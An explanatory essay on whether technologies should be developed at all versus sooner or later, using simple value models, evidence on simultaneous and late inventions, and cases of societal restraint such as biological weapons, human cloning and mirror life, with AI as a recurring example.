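# Whether to develop a technology, and whether it should come sooner or later

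## Two questions about a new technology

The development question is whether anyone should ever build a given technology. The timing question is whether, assuming the technology will arrive, it should arrive earlier or later than it otherwise would. Disputes over nuclear weapons, the editing of human embryos and artificial intelligence have involved both questions, and a word such as "pause" can express a view on either. Economists have studied the timing of innovations as a separate problem since at least the 1960s. Today the dispute over timing is most active around AI.

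Let T be the arrival date, when the technology first becomes usable, and let V(T) be the value of the world if the technology arrives then. V includes the technology's benefits and accidents, the losses to people who go without it while they wait, and everything else that happens in the meantime. V(never) is the value if the technology never arrives. The development question is whether V(T) is greater than V(never). The timing question is whether V rises or falls as T moves slightly later. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other, because V can be rising or falling whether V(T) is far above V(never) or far below it.

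### Yes, but later

Suppose a company could sell a new drug today, or spend five more years on trials that would let it remove a serious side effect. On some scale of value, selling now is worth 80, selling in five years is worth 90 (after subtracting the suffering of patients who wait), and never selling is worth 10. Even selling now is 70 points better than never selling, so the drug is clearly worth developing. Waiting five years adds another 10 points, so the drug should come later, and someone can argue for the extra trials without opposing the drug.

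If an arrival in the very distant future is worth about as much as no arrival, V must eventually stop rising and fall back towards 10. V therefore peaks at some best date, and after that date the same supporter wants the drug as soon as possible.

An older problem in economics resembles the drug example. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) considers a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. It argues that the government should compare building today with building at every later date, since it can choose only one. Building whenever the benefits exceed the costs is the wrong rule, even if the lost park counts as a cost, because nobody can undo the canal, while the government can always reverse a decision to wait. The two rules can give very different answers. Suppose the discount rate is 2 percent, and benefits have no trend but fluctuate with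 an annual variance of 0.02. A project whose benefits today exactly equal its costs is then still worth 25 cents per dollar of cost to an owner who can wait, and the owner does best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. Waiting is valuable here because the benefits are uncertain and the owner may learn that the project is a bad one and drop it, whereas in the drug example the gain comes from an improvement that everyone can foresee.

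The canal has one decision-maker. When there are several, development tends to come earlier. In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, the economist David Haddock adapted a 1968 analysis of innovation by Yoram Barzel to farmers considering a vacant plot in the American West. The resources needed to farm it earn 200 a year in the East. On the Western plot they would earn 200 in a certain year t, 10 more for each year after that and 10 less for each year before, so the plot should lie empty until t. But if the land goes to whoever occupies it first, a farmer will move at t−1, losing 10 for one year to secure all the later surplus. A rival will therefore move at t−2, and so on. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the race ends at t−10, when the Western farm earns only 100 and the early losses exactly cancel the later gains. In the notation above, competition has moved T earlier until V(T) equals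 V(never), which eliminates the entire benefit of farming the plot. Real innovators see less far ahead than these farmers, so total loss is probably the extreme case.

### No, but sooner

Someone can also oppose a technology and still prefer that it come sooner, though this combination sounds stranger. Suppose a program could identify anybody from the way they walk. A world without it is worth 0. If it arrives now, the world is worth −50, and if it arrives in ten years, −80, because by then cheap cameras on most streets and large databases will make the program far more harmful. An opponent should prevent the program if possible, and otherwise prefer that it arrive now, since −50 is better than −80.

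*Differential technological development* (2015), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell on which kinds of science might be worth speeding up, describes a version of this mechanism for AI. If advanced AI comes later, hardware and robotics may be more advanced by then, which could affect how powerful the AI is at first. GiveWell did not put a number on this effect, so the example is a reason to check the slope of V, but not evidence of which way V usually slopes.

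The opponent's preference for an early date is also limited to cases where they can shift the date by only a few years. If an arrival many centuries away is nearly as good as none, V must rise back from −80 towards 0 for very late dates, so an opponent who could delay the program by five hundred years should do so.

With the other two combinations added, there are four positions that a consistent person can hold:

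| | Sooner | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Develop** | A vaccine that has passed its trials, during an epidemic. Each month of waiting costs lives and teaches little. | The drug with the side effect. Its supporters want the five years of trials first. |
| **Do not develop** | The walking-recognition program. Opponents who cannot stop it want legislators to meet it while cameras are still few. | A cheap new weapon against which defences are improving. Opponents who cannot stop it want every year of preparation they can get. |

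The table leaves out people whose answer on whether to develop a technology depends on when it would arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a prominent example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI. Yet on Bostrom's reading, they seem to favour building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) eventually, after a presumably very long delay. If so, they think getting superintelligence soon would be far worse than never getting it, but getting it much later would be better than never. Their answer to the development question would then strictly be yes, although they campaign for a ban.

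### What an actor can change

Which question applies depends on what the person asking can do. One chemist among hundreds who turns down a project can usually change only its date, so V(never) doesn't bear on that chemist's decision, though it may bear on what to hope for. A treaty among all the states able to build a technology might prevent it from ever arriving, so the people drafting it do have to compare V(T) with V(never). Governments acting alone and large funders fall somewhere in between. Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, then turns to the choice of a date and warns that nobody can simply set one. His technological completion conjecture, as EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states it, is that people will eventually obtain every physically possible capability provided that research does not cease. If the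 conjecture is right, almost everyone faces only the timing question.

The two questions are also linked when a delay changes the chance that the technology arrives at all. Suppose that if the drug is delayed by five years, the company will give up for good with probability p. Waiting is then worth 90(1 − p) + 10p, which beats 80 only if p is below 1 in 8. A supporter who wants "yes, but later" should therefore drop the "later" if more than 1 in 8 such delays become permanent. For the walking-recognition program, a ten-year delay that has probability q of becoming permanent is worth −80(1 − q), which beats −50 once q exceeds 3 in 8. An opponent who sees a 40 percent chance that the delay becomes permanent should support it, even though a late arrival would be worse than an early one.

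There is also more than one date that could come sooner or later. Invention is when somebody first makes the technology work, perhaps only once in a laboratory. Deployment is when somebody puts it to use outside the laboratory, and wide use is when enough people have it to change how they live. A company may hold a finished drug for years before a regulator licenses it, and most patients may get it only after the patent lapses. One can consistently want invention sooner and deployment later, for instance because researchers can test a finished system better than a plan for one. Bostrom's 2026 models allow for this by adding a deliberate pause after AI becomes deployable. He also notes that AI may launch through a series of partial releases, in which case a single launch date T is a simplification.

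### Terms for comparing dates

To judge an action that affects when a technology arrives, we have to compare it with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. A marginal shift is a small change in the arrival date, such as a week, a month or a year, to which the rest of the world can respond.

GiveWell's post contains a worked example of a marginal shift, an estimate of how the risk of human extinction by 2100 changes if advanced AI arrives one, five or ten years sooner. It doesn't address whether anyone should build advanced AI. The median estimate in a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference was a total risk of 19 percent, with 5 percentage points of it from AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015, which gives about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safely developed AI would make those other risks negligible. Arrival one year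 earlier therefore lowers total risk unless it raises the risk from AI by more than 0.16 points, or about 3.3 percent of the original 5 points. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, each lost year adds only 0.125 points, so speeding up is slightly safer on those figures. GiveWell had little confidence in the survey and said that other plausible inputs reverse the result.

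GiveWell's even spread is a crude approximation of a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. When a hazard rate is constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate. In Bostrom's example, healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year, so a person who stayed at that rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 years. Hazards that continue while the world waits for a protective technology are a reason not to delay it, while any hazard that the technology itself would bring is a reason to delay.

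V also depends on whose interests go into it. A person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, judges outcomes by the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view judges them by all the value they contain, including the lives of people who might come to exist. So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the slope of V. For example, delaying a powerful medical technology by ten years may lead to the deaths of existing patients but slightly lower the chance that humanity dies out. Someone with a person-affecting view will probably reject that trade, while someone with an impersonal view may accept it.

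### Two common errors

The more tempting mistake is to infer that because a technology is good, sooner is better. The drug example shows that this doesn't follow for a single product, and Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that it can fail even for progress as a whole. Suppose science, wealth, institutions and morals all jump one year ahead of where they would have been, in a world where quality of life rises steadily until human history ends. If the end comes on a fixed date, say from an asteroid, people skip one year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, higher quality, which is a clear improvement. But if the end comes from something people invent, it also arrives a year early, so they lose the year at today's quality and gain nothing in return.

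Forethought does not say which kind of end is more likely, and the argument does not show that progress is bad. Progress may well be better than stasis under both assumptions. Supporters of faster progress often treat this as settling the timing question, but it only answers the development question. The argument also applies only when all technologies are sped up or delayed together. Changing the timing of one technology alone changes the order in which technologies arrive, and that may be reason enough to hurry a good one.

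The other error is to infer "my contribution changes nothing" from "it will come anyway". *But it will happen anyway*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, considers several things people might mean by the second claim. As a prediction it is false, since nobody thinks that experiments like those of the Nazi doctors are inevitable merely because they are conceivable. As advice to focus on limiting harm, it may suit a moderate wrong but be a moral compromise when the wrong is grave. According to the post, the best reading is a plea for humility: today's objectors should be less sure of themselves, because many practices that people once found repugnant now seem harmless.

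None of these readings supports the second half. Even if arrival is certain, the date is not, and the value of moving it is the slope of V multiplied by the size of the shift. If a researcher's only effect on the drug project is to bring the sale forward by one month, and V rises in a straight line from 80 to 90 over five years, or 2 points a year, then the researcher's counterfactual effect is about −0.17 points. It would be wrong to call this effect zero, or to credit the researcher with the 70 points by which the drug beats no drug. The researcher's effect is slightly negative even though the project is well worth doing.

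For the walking-recognition program, V falls by 3 points a year, so an engineer who brings it forward by a month makes the world 0.25 points better. That gain does not by itself make it permissible to build the program, because the calculation leaves out the engineer's other effects, such as training colleagues who go on to build worse things, and assumes that only consequences matter. Practical Ethics points out that a practice does not stop being wrong because many people come to accept it, and an opponent of the program can consider an early arrival the lesser evil and still refuse to work on it.

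## The case that a feasible technology will arrive anyway

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful version of "it will come anyway". In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

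The broader version on the EA Forum omits the words "important basic", and without them the claim is almost certainly false. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg notes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while people have finite time and resources, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg doesn't count this against the conjecture, because what matters is whether people gain a capability, whichever device provides it. Charles Babbage designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century, but engineers completed most of one only in 1991. Electronic computers had been doing the same work for decades by then, so the capability didn't depend on anyone building Babbage's machine.

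Bostrom gives two reasons why a neglected capability should eventually be developed. Researchers may reach it by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring.

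The conjecture could still be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never develop something they could, even while research continues elsewhere. One can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met, for example because humanity may die out first.

Sandberg adds that the more groups are able to develop a technology, the more likely it is that at least one will, even if doing so is a mistake. If each group independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with ten groups and about 95 percent with 300. This effect, known as the unilateralist's curse, is weaker when the groups share information. It applies only where one group can develop the technology alone, which is true of some software and much less true of a project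 that needs a state's budget.

If the conjecture and its condition are both true, policy can still affect when technologies arrive, in what order and in what circumstances. Bostrom says the results may depend on that order and on the laws and customs around the technologies, and that obtaining a capability doesn't imply anyone will use it. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the massive epidemics in the Americas. He also thinks the conjecture is a good reason to try to make it false, since people would otherwise eventually obtain any capability that could end civilisation.

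### In the end, within decades, or whatever anyone does

Someone who says a technology "will come anyway" may mean that it is certain to arrive eventually, that it is certain to arrive within a few decades, or that nothing anyone does will affect its arrival. Bostrom's conjecture supports only the first claim, and he says that funding can bring some capabilities sooner.

A simple model shows how much these claims differ. Suppose that invention, like the disasters discussed earlier, has a yearly hazard rate, h. The chance that the technology has not been invented after t years is (1 − h)^t, which shrinks towards zero for any fixed h above zero, so the technology is certain to arrive eventually. But if h is 0.1 percent, the chance that it arrives within 30 years is only 3 percent, and the average wait is 1,000 years. A funder who doubles h cuts the average wait to 500 years.

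Even when a technology is almost certain to arrive within decades, its arrival date can vary by years. If the chance of arrival is 20 percent in each year until it arrives, arrival within 30 years is 99.9 percent likely and the average wait is 5 years. If the yearly chance is 10 percent instead, arrival within 30 years is still 96 percent likely, but the average wait doubles to 10 years.

Let h be the chance that a technology arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Whether the technology is certain to arrive eventually depends on how h changes over time. If h starts at 10 percent and halves every year as people lose interest, it never reaches zero, yet there is about an 81 percent chance that the technology never arrives. Bostrom's argument that neglected work becomes easier is a reason to expect h to rise instead. Most of the evidence on the size of h for real inventions comes from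 cases in which several people invented the same thing.

### Simultaneous invention

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) compiled the classic list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their remark on electric trains, which at least six men claimed to have developed independently: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They concluded that once the preconditions for an invention are in place, as the railroad and the motor were here, it does not depend on any single inventor.

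Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that a discovery made only once needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, much of whose work stayed unknown after his death until other scientists made the same discoveries. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

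Merton's hypothesis that every scientific discovery is "in principle" one that several people would make independently is hard to test because of the words "in principle". When only one person made a discovery, a defender can say that the rivals stopped working on it when they heard the news. Rivals often do stop, so this reply has some merit, but it could explain away any number of discoveries made by only one person.

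The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, argues that lists of examples show only that several people can have the same idea, not how often they do. Studies that start from a whole population of ideas find low rates. Structural biologists submit almost every protein model to a shared database before publication, and Hill and Stein found independent discovery for 2.9 percent of the proteins there. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that a competitor reached the result first on about 2.5 percent of projects. The rate is far lower among US patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02 percent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

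Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that it is still unpublished is 54 to 67 percent after 20 years and 5 to 13 percent after a century. On these figures, an ordinary research result will probably arrive eventually, but probably not within two decades.

Important ideas seem to have more people who would find them if the original discoverer didn't. In the protein data, papers on structures that several teams had found received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy supposes, without having measured it, that an important idea might have a 10 percent chance of being found each year. At that rate, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is 12 percent.

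In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for independent attempts at each. In 105 cases, somebody else had at least described a plausible mechanism or made a serious attempt, and in 72 of those, somebody else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Independence was sometimes hard to judge. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a way to vulcanise rubber, but apparently only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

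Potter's 72 cases are 38 percent of his list. That is many times Clancy's rates, and the importance of the inventions probably explains much of the difference. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the law professor Mark Lemley, reports a much higher share, "almost all", from surveys of significant technologies. Lemley adds that true singletons often began with an accident or an experimental error. Those inventions are unlikely to have been inevitable, because a second inventor would have needed similar luck.

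### The inventions nobody made

All these counts include only things that somebody discovered or invented, so a high share of multiples is compatible with many missed inventions.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the share of feasible inventions that nobody makes. Suppose that each feasible invention of a period attracts a random number of independent inventors, following a Poisson distribution with the same average m for all. The share that nobody makes is then e^(−m). Among those that are made, the share with exactly one inventor is m/(e^m − 1). If 38 percent of Potter's inventions had several successful inventors, 62 percent had one, so m is about 0.9 and nobody made about 41 percent of the feasible inventions.

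It isn't safe to treat that as an estimate, because the model leaves out two things that would change the result in opposite directions. Rivals who hear of a success stop working, so the true m is probably higher than 0.9 and the missed share lower. But if nobody worked on half of all feasible inventions and the model described only the other half, Potter's list would look the same and the missed share would be about 70 percent.

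A better test would be to separate two groups of researchers and check whether both find the same things. Clancy discusses two periods that come close. During the First World War, the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 percent, and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed fields in which Americans did little. In 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis described asking a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and learning that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

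These cases are evidence against a general rule that feasible results arrive within decades, at least for specialised results. They are weaker evidence about the most important ones. Clancy notes that the total number of mathematics papers and the citations to them changed little after the Soviet work became available. The most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or mathematicians on both sides may have already found them.

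### Inventions that came late

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a second project by Potter, who used the AI model Claude to estimate how early each of many inventions could have appeared. Most came fairly soon after they became possible. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines existed from about 1880, so an aeroplane was feasible by the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning came quite late. The feasibility dates are Claude's judgements, though Potter has published the prompt and outputs for others to check.

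Anaesthesia is a good example because the chemist Humphry Davy suggested in print in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons did not take up anaesthetics until the 1840s.

Other popular examples of late inventions need more care. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Jason Crawford (2022) proposes first asking whether the invention was technically possible and whether there was a market for it. People often date wheeled luggage to the 1970s, thousands of years after the wheel, and Bernard Sadow did receive a US patent for rolling luggage in 1972. But other inventors had patented wheeled cases decades earlier, when the market was weak because porters still carried many travellers' bags. Wheeled luggage came into wide use only after large airports made more passengers take their own suitcases on long walks.

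The hot air balloon is a stronger case, because it seems to have been possible for many centuries before anyone flew in one. Tradition dates Chinese sky lanterns, small paper balloons with a flame inside, to around the third century, but people first flew in a balloon in 1783. Size explains part of the delay. A cubic metre of air at 100 °C is about 0.25 kg lighter than one at 20 °C, so a lantern holding a tenth of a cubic metre can lift some 25 grams. Lifting a 75 kg person takes about 300 cubic metres, plus more to lift the balloon itself. A balloon that large needs a lot of light and fairly airtight material, but China had silk and paper throughout. Cost may have been the obstacle, or nobody may have seen a use for such a balloon.

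The wheel in the Americas is an intermediate case. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small figurines with wheels, but archaeologists have found no carts from before the Europeans arrived. The lack of suitable draught animals may explain the missing carts, but it doesn't explain why there were no wheelbarrows.

"Eventually" can therefore mean centuries, even when the parts are available. The late cases also suggest that some inventions could have come much earlier. If a few surgeons had followed up Davy's suggestion, anaesthesia might have arrived decades sooner. It is less clear that people could have delayed inventions as easily. Persuading people to stop may delay an invention for a long time if only one or two are working on it, but one person stopping makes little difference when many are. People in England and Scotland, for example, tried to build a mechanical reaper more than 30 times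 between 1786 and 1831.

If people can see in advance that a technology would be important, it is reasonable to assume by default that it will arrive within a few decades of becoming feasible. Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter is less worried because his list includes some inventions of that kind and the rate of multiples is still high, but he calls this weak evidence. He did not calculate separate rates for the two groups, and his list cannot include the most delayed inventions, which nobody has made yet.

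### Kahane's objections

In a 2009 Practical Ethics post, the philosopher Guy Kahane argued against the claim that "it will happen anyway". His factual objection, which uses the Nazi doctors as its example, works against the claim that nothing anyone does matters. It does little to rebut Bostrom's conjecture, which concerns capabilities, because a society can refuse a cruel experiment and still learn the same physiology another way. The Nazi experiments also took place, so they are an odd example of something that moral opposition prevented.

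Later events fit Kahane's other example better. He thought opponents of abortion might overturn some of the law that had made it widespread in the United States. In 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, and more than a dozen states then banned most abortions. Legal use of abortion changed a great deal even though the medical capability remained.

Kahane grants that people will probably develop an advance, use it widely and come to accept it if enough of them find it attractive and beneficial and it causes no deep and lasting repugnance in large parts of the population. This prediction is much weaker than a claim of inevitability, and the evidence for it may still be biased, because people more easily remember innovations that are still in use after their critics gave up than those that critics stopped early.

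Such predictions don't make an abhorrent practice right, as Kahane says, but they do affect how its opponents should respond. The advice to limit the harm instead of campaigning assumes that campaigning is futile, but a campaign that delays a harmful practice by 30 years spares a generation, even if the practice is certain to come afterwards.

Kahane also warns against too much moralising. Someone who had only weighed the moral pros and cons of television or the internet would have missed how much they were changing human life. That is a reason to study a technology's effects as well as judge it, but it doesn't show that no one can control those effects or when they occur.

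Kahane's plea for humility relies on the mistakes of past objectors, but supporters have been wrong too. Many respected scientists and several governments supported eugenics in the early twentieth century, and its critics turned out to be right. This history gives both supporters and objectors reason to doubt their moral judgement, but it gives neither side a reason to think that a particular technology will arrive.

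## The case that societies can decide against a technology

Kahane objected to the claim that people must accept whatever becomes possible. Nine years earlier, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had named technologies he wanted people to give up. In an essay for Wired (2000), Joy warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) could produce things that copy themselves. He considered two other ways to survive them, but moving into space would leave most people behind, and a shield against self-copying machines might malfunction and attack the biosphere. He therefore argued for relinquishment, which meant holding back from technologies that are too dangerous, even if this required "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

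Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries. On Joy's account, creating the weapons would take enormous effort, but copying them would then be easy, so the United States would be safer without them. He expected cheating to be harder to detect with the new technologies, because companies would develop them for sale and forbidden work would look much like permitted work. Inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, and engineers would need to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and have the courage to report violations.

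In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), the technology researchers John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had overlooked the ways societies already restrain technologies. Forecasters who look only at a technology miss the regulators, costs and public hostility it will meet. In 1974 nuclear experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. In the late 1990s both supporters and critics thought genetically modified crops were unstoppable, but within a few years the crops had met regulation in Europe, protests in India and boycotts in Asia.

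Later events support only part of this reply. Opponents kept genetically modified crops out of some places, but farmers still planted about 190 million hectares of them in 2019, more than four times the area in 2000. Very little of that was in the European Union. Brown and Duguid also reassured readers that computers were almost as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old, but that reassurance no longer holds. The restraints they describe mostly affect how people use a technology and how fast it spreads, whereas Joy wanted some technologies never to exist.

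### How often people hold back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks it is common for societies to hold back from technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of caution or on ethical grounds, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). The US drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infections kill about 500,000 people a year. Countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions without a treaty.

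Grace also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, though bacterial illnesses were killing some 300,000 Americans a year. This is weaker evidence for a real choice than the vaccine trials are, because researchers neglected penicillin without deciding against it, just as surgeons before the 1840s ignored Davy's suggestion about nitrous oxide.

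Grace uses a simple game to answer the common objection that rivals will build whatever a cautious country gives up. Two players each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. A player loses 1 unit by building, and takes the other's 10 units by building alone. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p that both players lose everything, a loss of 10 units each.

If the rival holds back, building is worth −1 − 10p + 10(1 − p), or 9 − 20p, which beats the 0 from holding back only if p is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, holding back loses 10 units whatever happens, while building loses 1 + 10p, so building is better if p is below 90 percent. Grace works through the case where p is 50 percent and each player does best by copying the other. Whether both are holding back or both are building, neither then gains by being the only one to switch.

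Grace says that the numbers are invented, and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the price of the research. If that loss is 1,000 units instead of 10, the 45 percent threshold falls below 1 percent, but the 90 percent threshold doesn't move. Mutual restraint is then stable even at quite low levels of risk, but a mutual race is still stable at nearly all levels. The game supports restraint only if each side can see that the other is holding back and agrees about the danger.

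Grace's essay is mostly about timing. She lists a permanent end to intrinsically unsafe systems among the possible results of slowing AI, but she expects delay to be finite by default and finds it hard to understand the fear that a halt would last forever.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three of them:

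- Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
- Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive. Korzekwa puts the cost to some of them at tens of billions of dollars a year, while the table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has $1–10 billion.
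- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first such trial for a covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can outweigh large incentives, especially when regulation backs them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might not have survived the reaction. But geoengineering is the only case that comes close to a worldwide refusal, and the norm against studying it was fragile. In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a widely cited paper on cooling the planet with aerosols, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

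The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive in only a few of Maas's cases. In others, officials were fighting each other or thought the technology would not work.

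Some of the examples need more care. Maas says drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but batteries then stored so little energy that limited range alone might explain the switch. He also counts Project West Ford, a plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, as abandoned, but the United States launched the needles in 1963 and then lost interest as communications satellites improved.

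### Biological weapons

By 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union both had biological weapons, so it was too late to decide against inventing them. More than 180 states have since joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, agreeing not to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. Sandberg notes that the convention lacks enforcement, while a fairly effective organisation supports the treaty against chemical weapons.

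The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation, as cover for a much larger weapons programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. One of the convention's three official custodians had therefore broken it for most of its first two decades. Korzekwa warns that governments will do things widely seen as unethical if they can keep them secret, and he calls this the best example he can think of.

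The strength of the incentive to build biological weapons is hard to judge. The United States had nuclear weapons and lost little by giving up biological ones, which are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, and its leaders still thought biological weapons were worth the expense and the risk of being caught. The Soviet breach is evidence that the ban was weak, but also that the weapons it banned had some value. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating as well until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. If his colleagues thought the same, regular inspections might have removed one of their motives for cheating.

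The American renunciation has lasted more than fifty years. Sandberg thinks the taboo still slows the spread of these weapons, at least for now.

### Human reproductive cloning

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, and most countries soon banned the use of cloning to make a child. The United States has no federal ban, however, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding. Even so, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned person in the 29 years since Dolly was announced. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never proved it.

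Sandberg attributes the success in preventing human cloning simply to very low demand. Grace includes cloning among technologies with substantial economic value, and argues that genetic manipulation of people would make countries more competitive. Both could be right, because a country might eventually gain from having more people with rare talents even if few people would pay for cloning now. The gain would arrive decades later, no clinic could charge for it, and most infertile couples have other ways to have a child.

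The procedure was also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a doctor with a similar success rate in people would cause many miscarriages and probably some severe disabilities. Gene editing of embryos faced a similar taboo but was technically much easier. He Jiankui announced the birth of two edited babies in 2018, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. One ambitious researcher was enough to break that taboo, which suggests that the taboo on cloning has held in large part because demand is low and the procedure is difficult.

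### Mirror life

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create one and, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, supported the call with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems and predators recognise other organisms largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. British government science advisers have pointed out that its structure might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, the Russian-language news site KZ24 (2026) reports.

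Several of the scientists had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Their motives included curiosity and manufacturing. Mirror molecules can make longer-lasting drugs, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains that mirror bacteria could produce them in bulk. The scientists wanted research on mirror molecules to continue under supervision, but asked funders to refuse projects aimed at a living mirror cell, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2024) reported.

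Institutions have responded with advice. Participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while the British research funder UKRI only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a first step towards regulation. In February 2026 the World Health Organization advised clear limits on self-replicating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

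RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026), published in July, is the most ambitious proposal so far. It sets out a strategy for stopping anyone anywhere from creating mirror life. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, because the materials are available worldwide and secrecy would encourage a race. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported in October that the American and Chinese presidents were due to discuss a ban at their September meeting, but this is unconfirmed.

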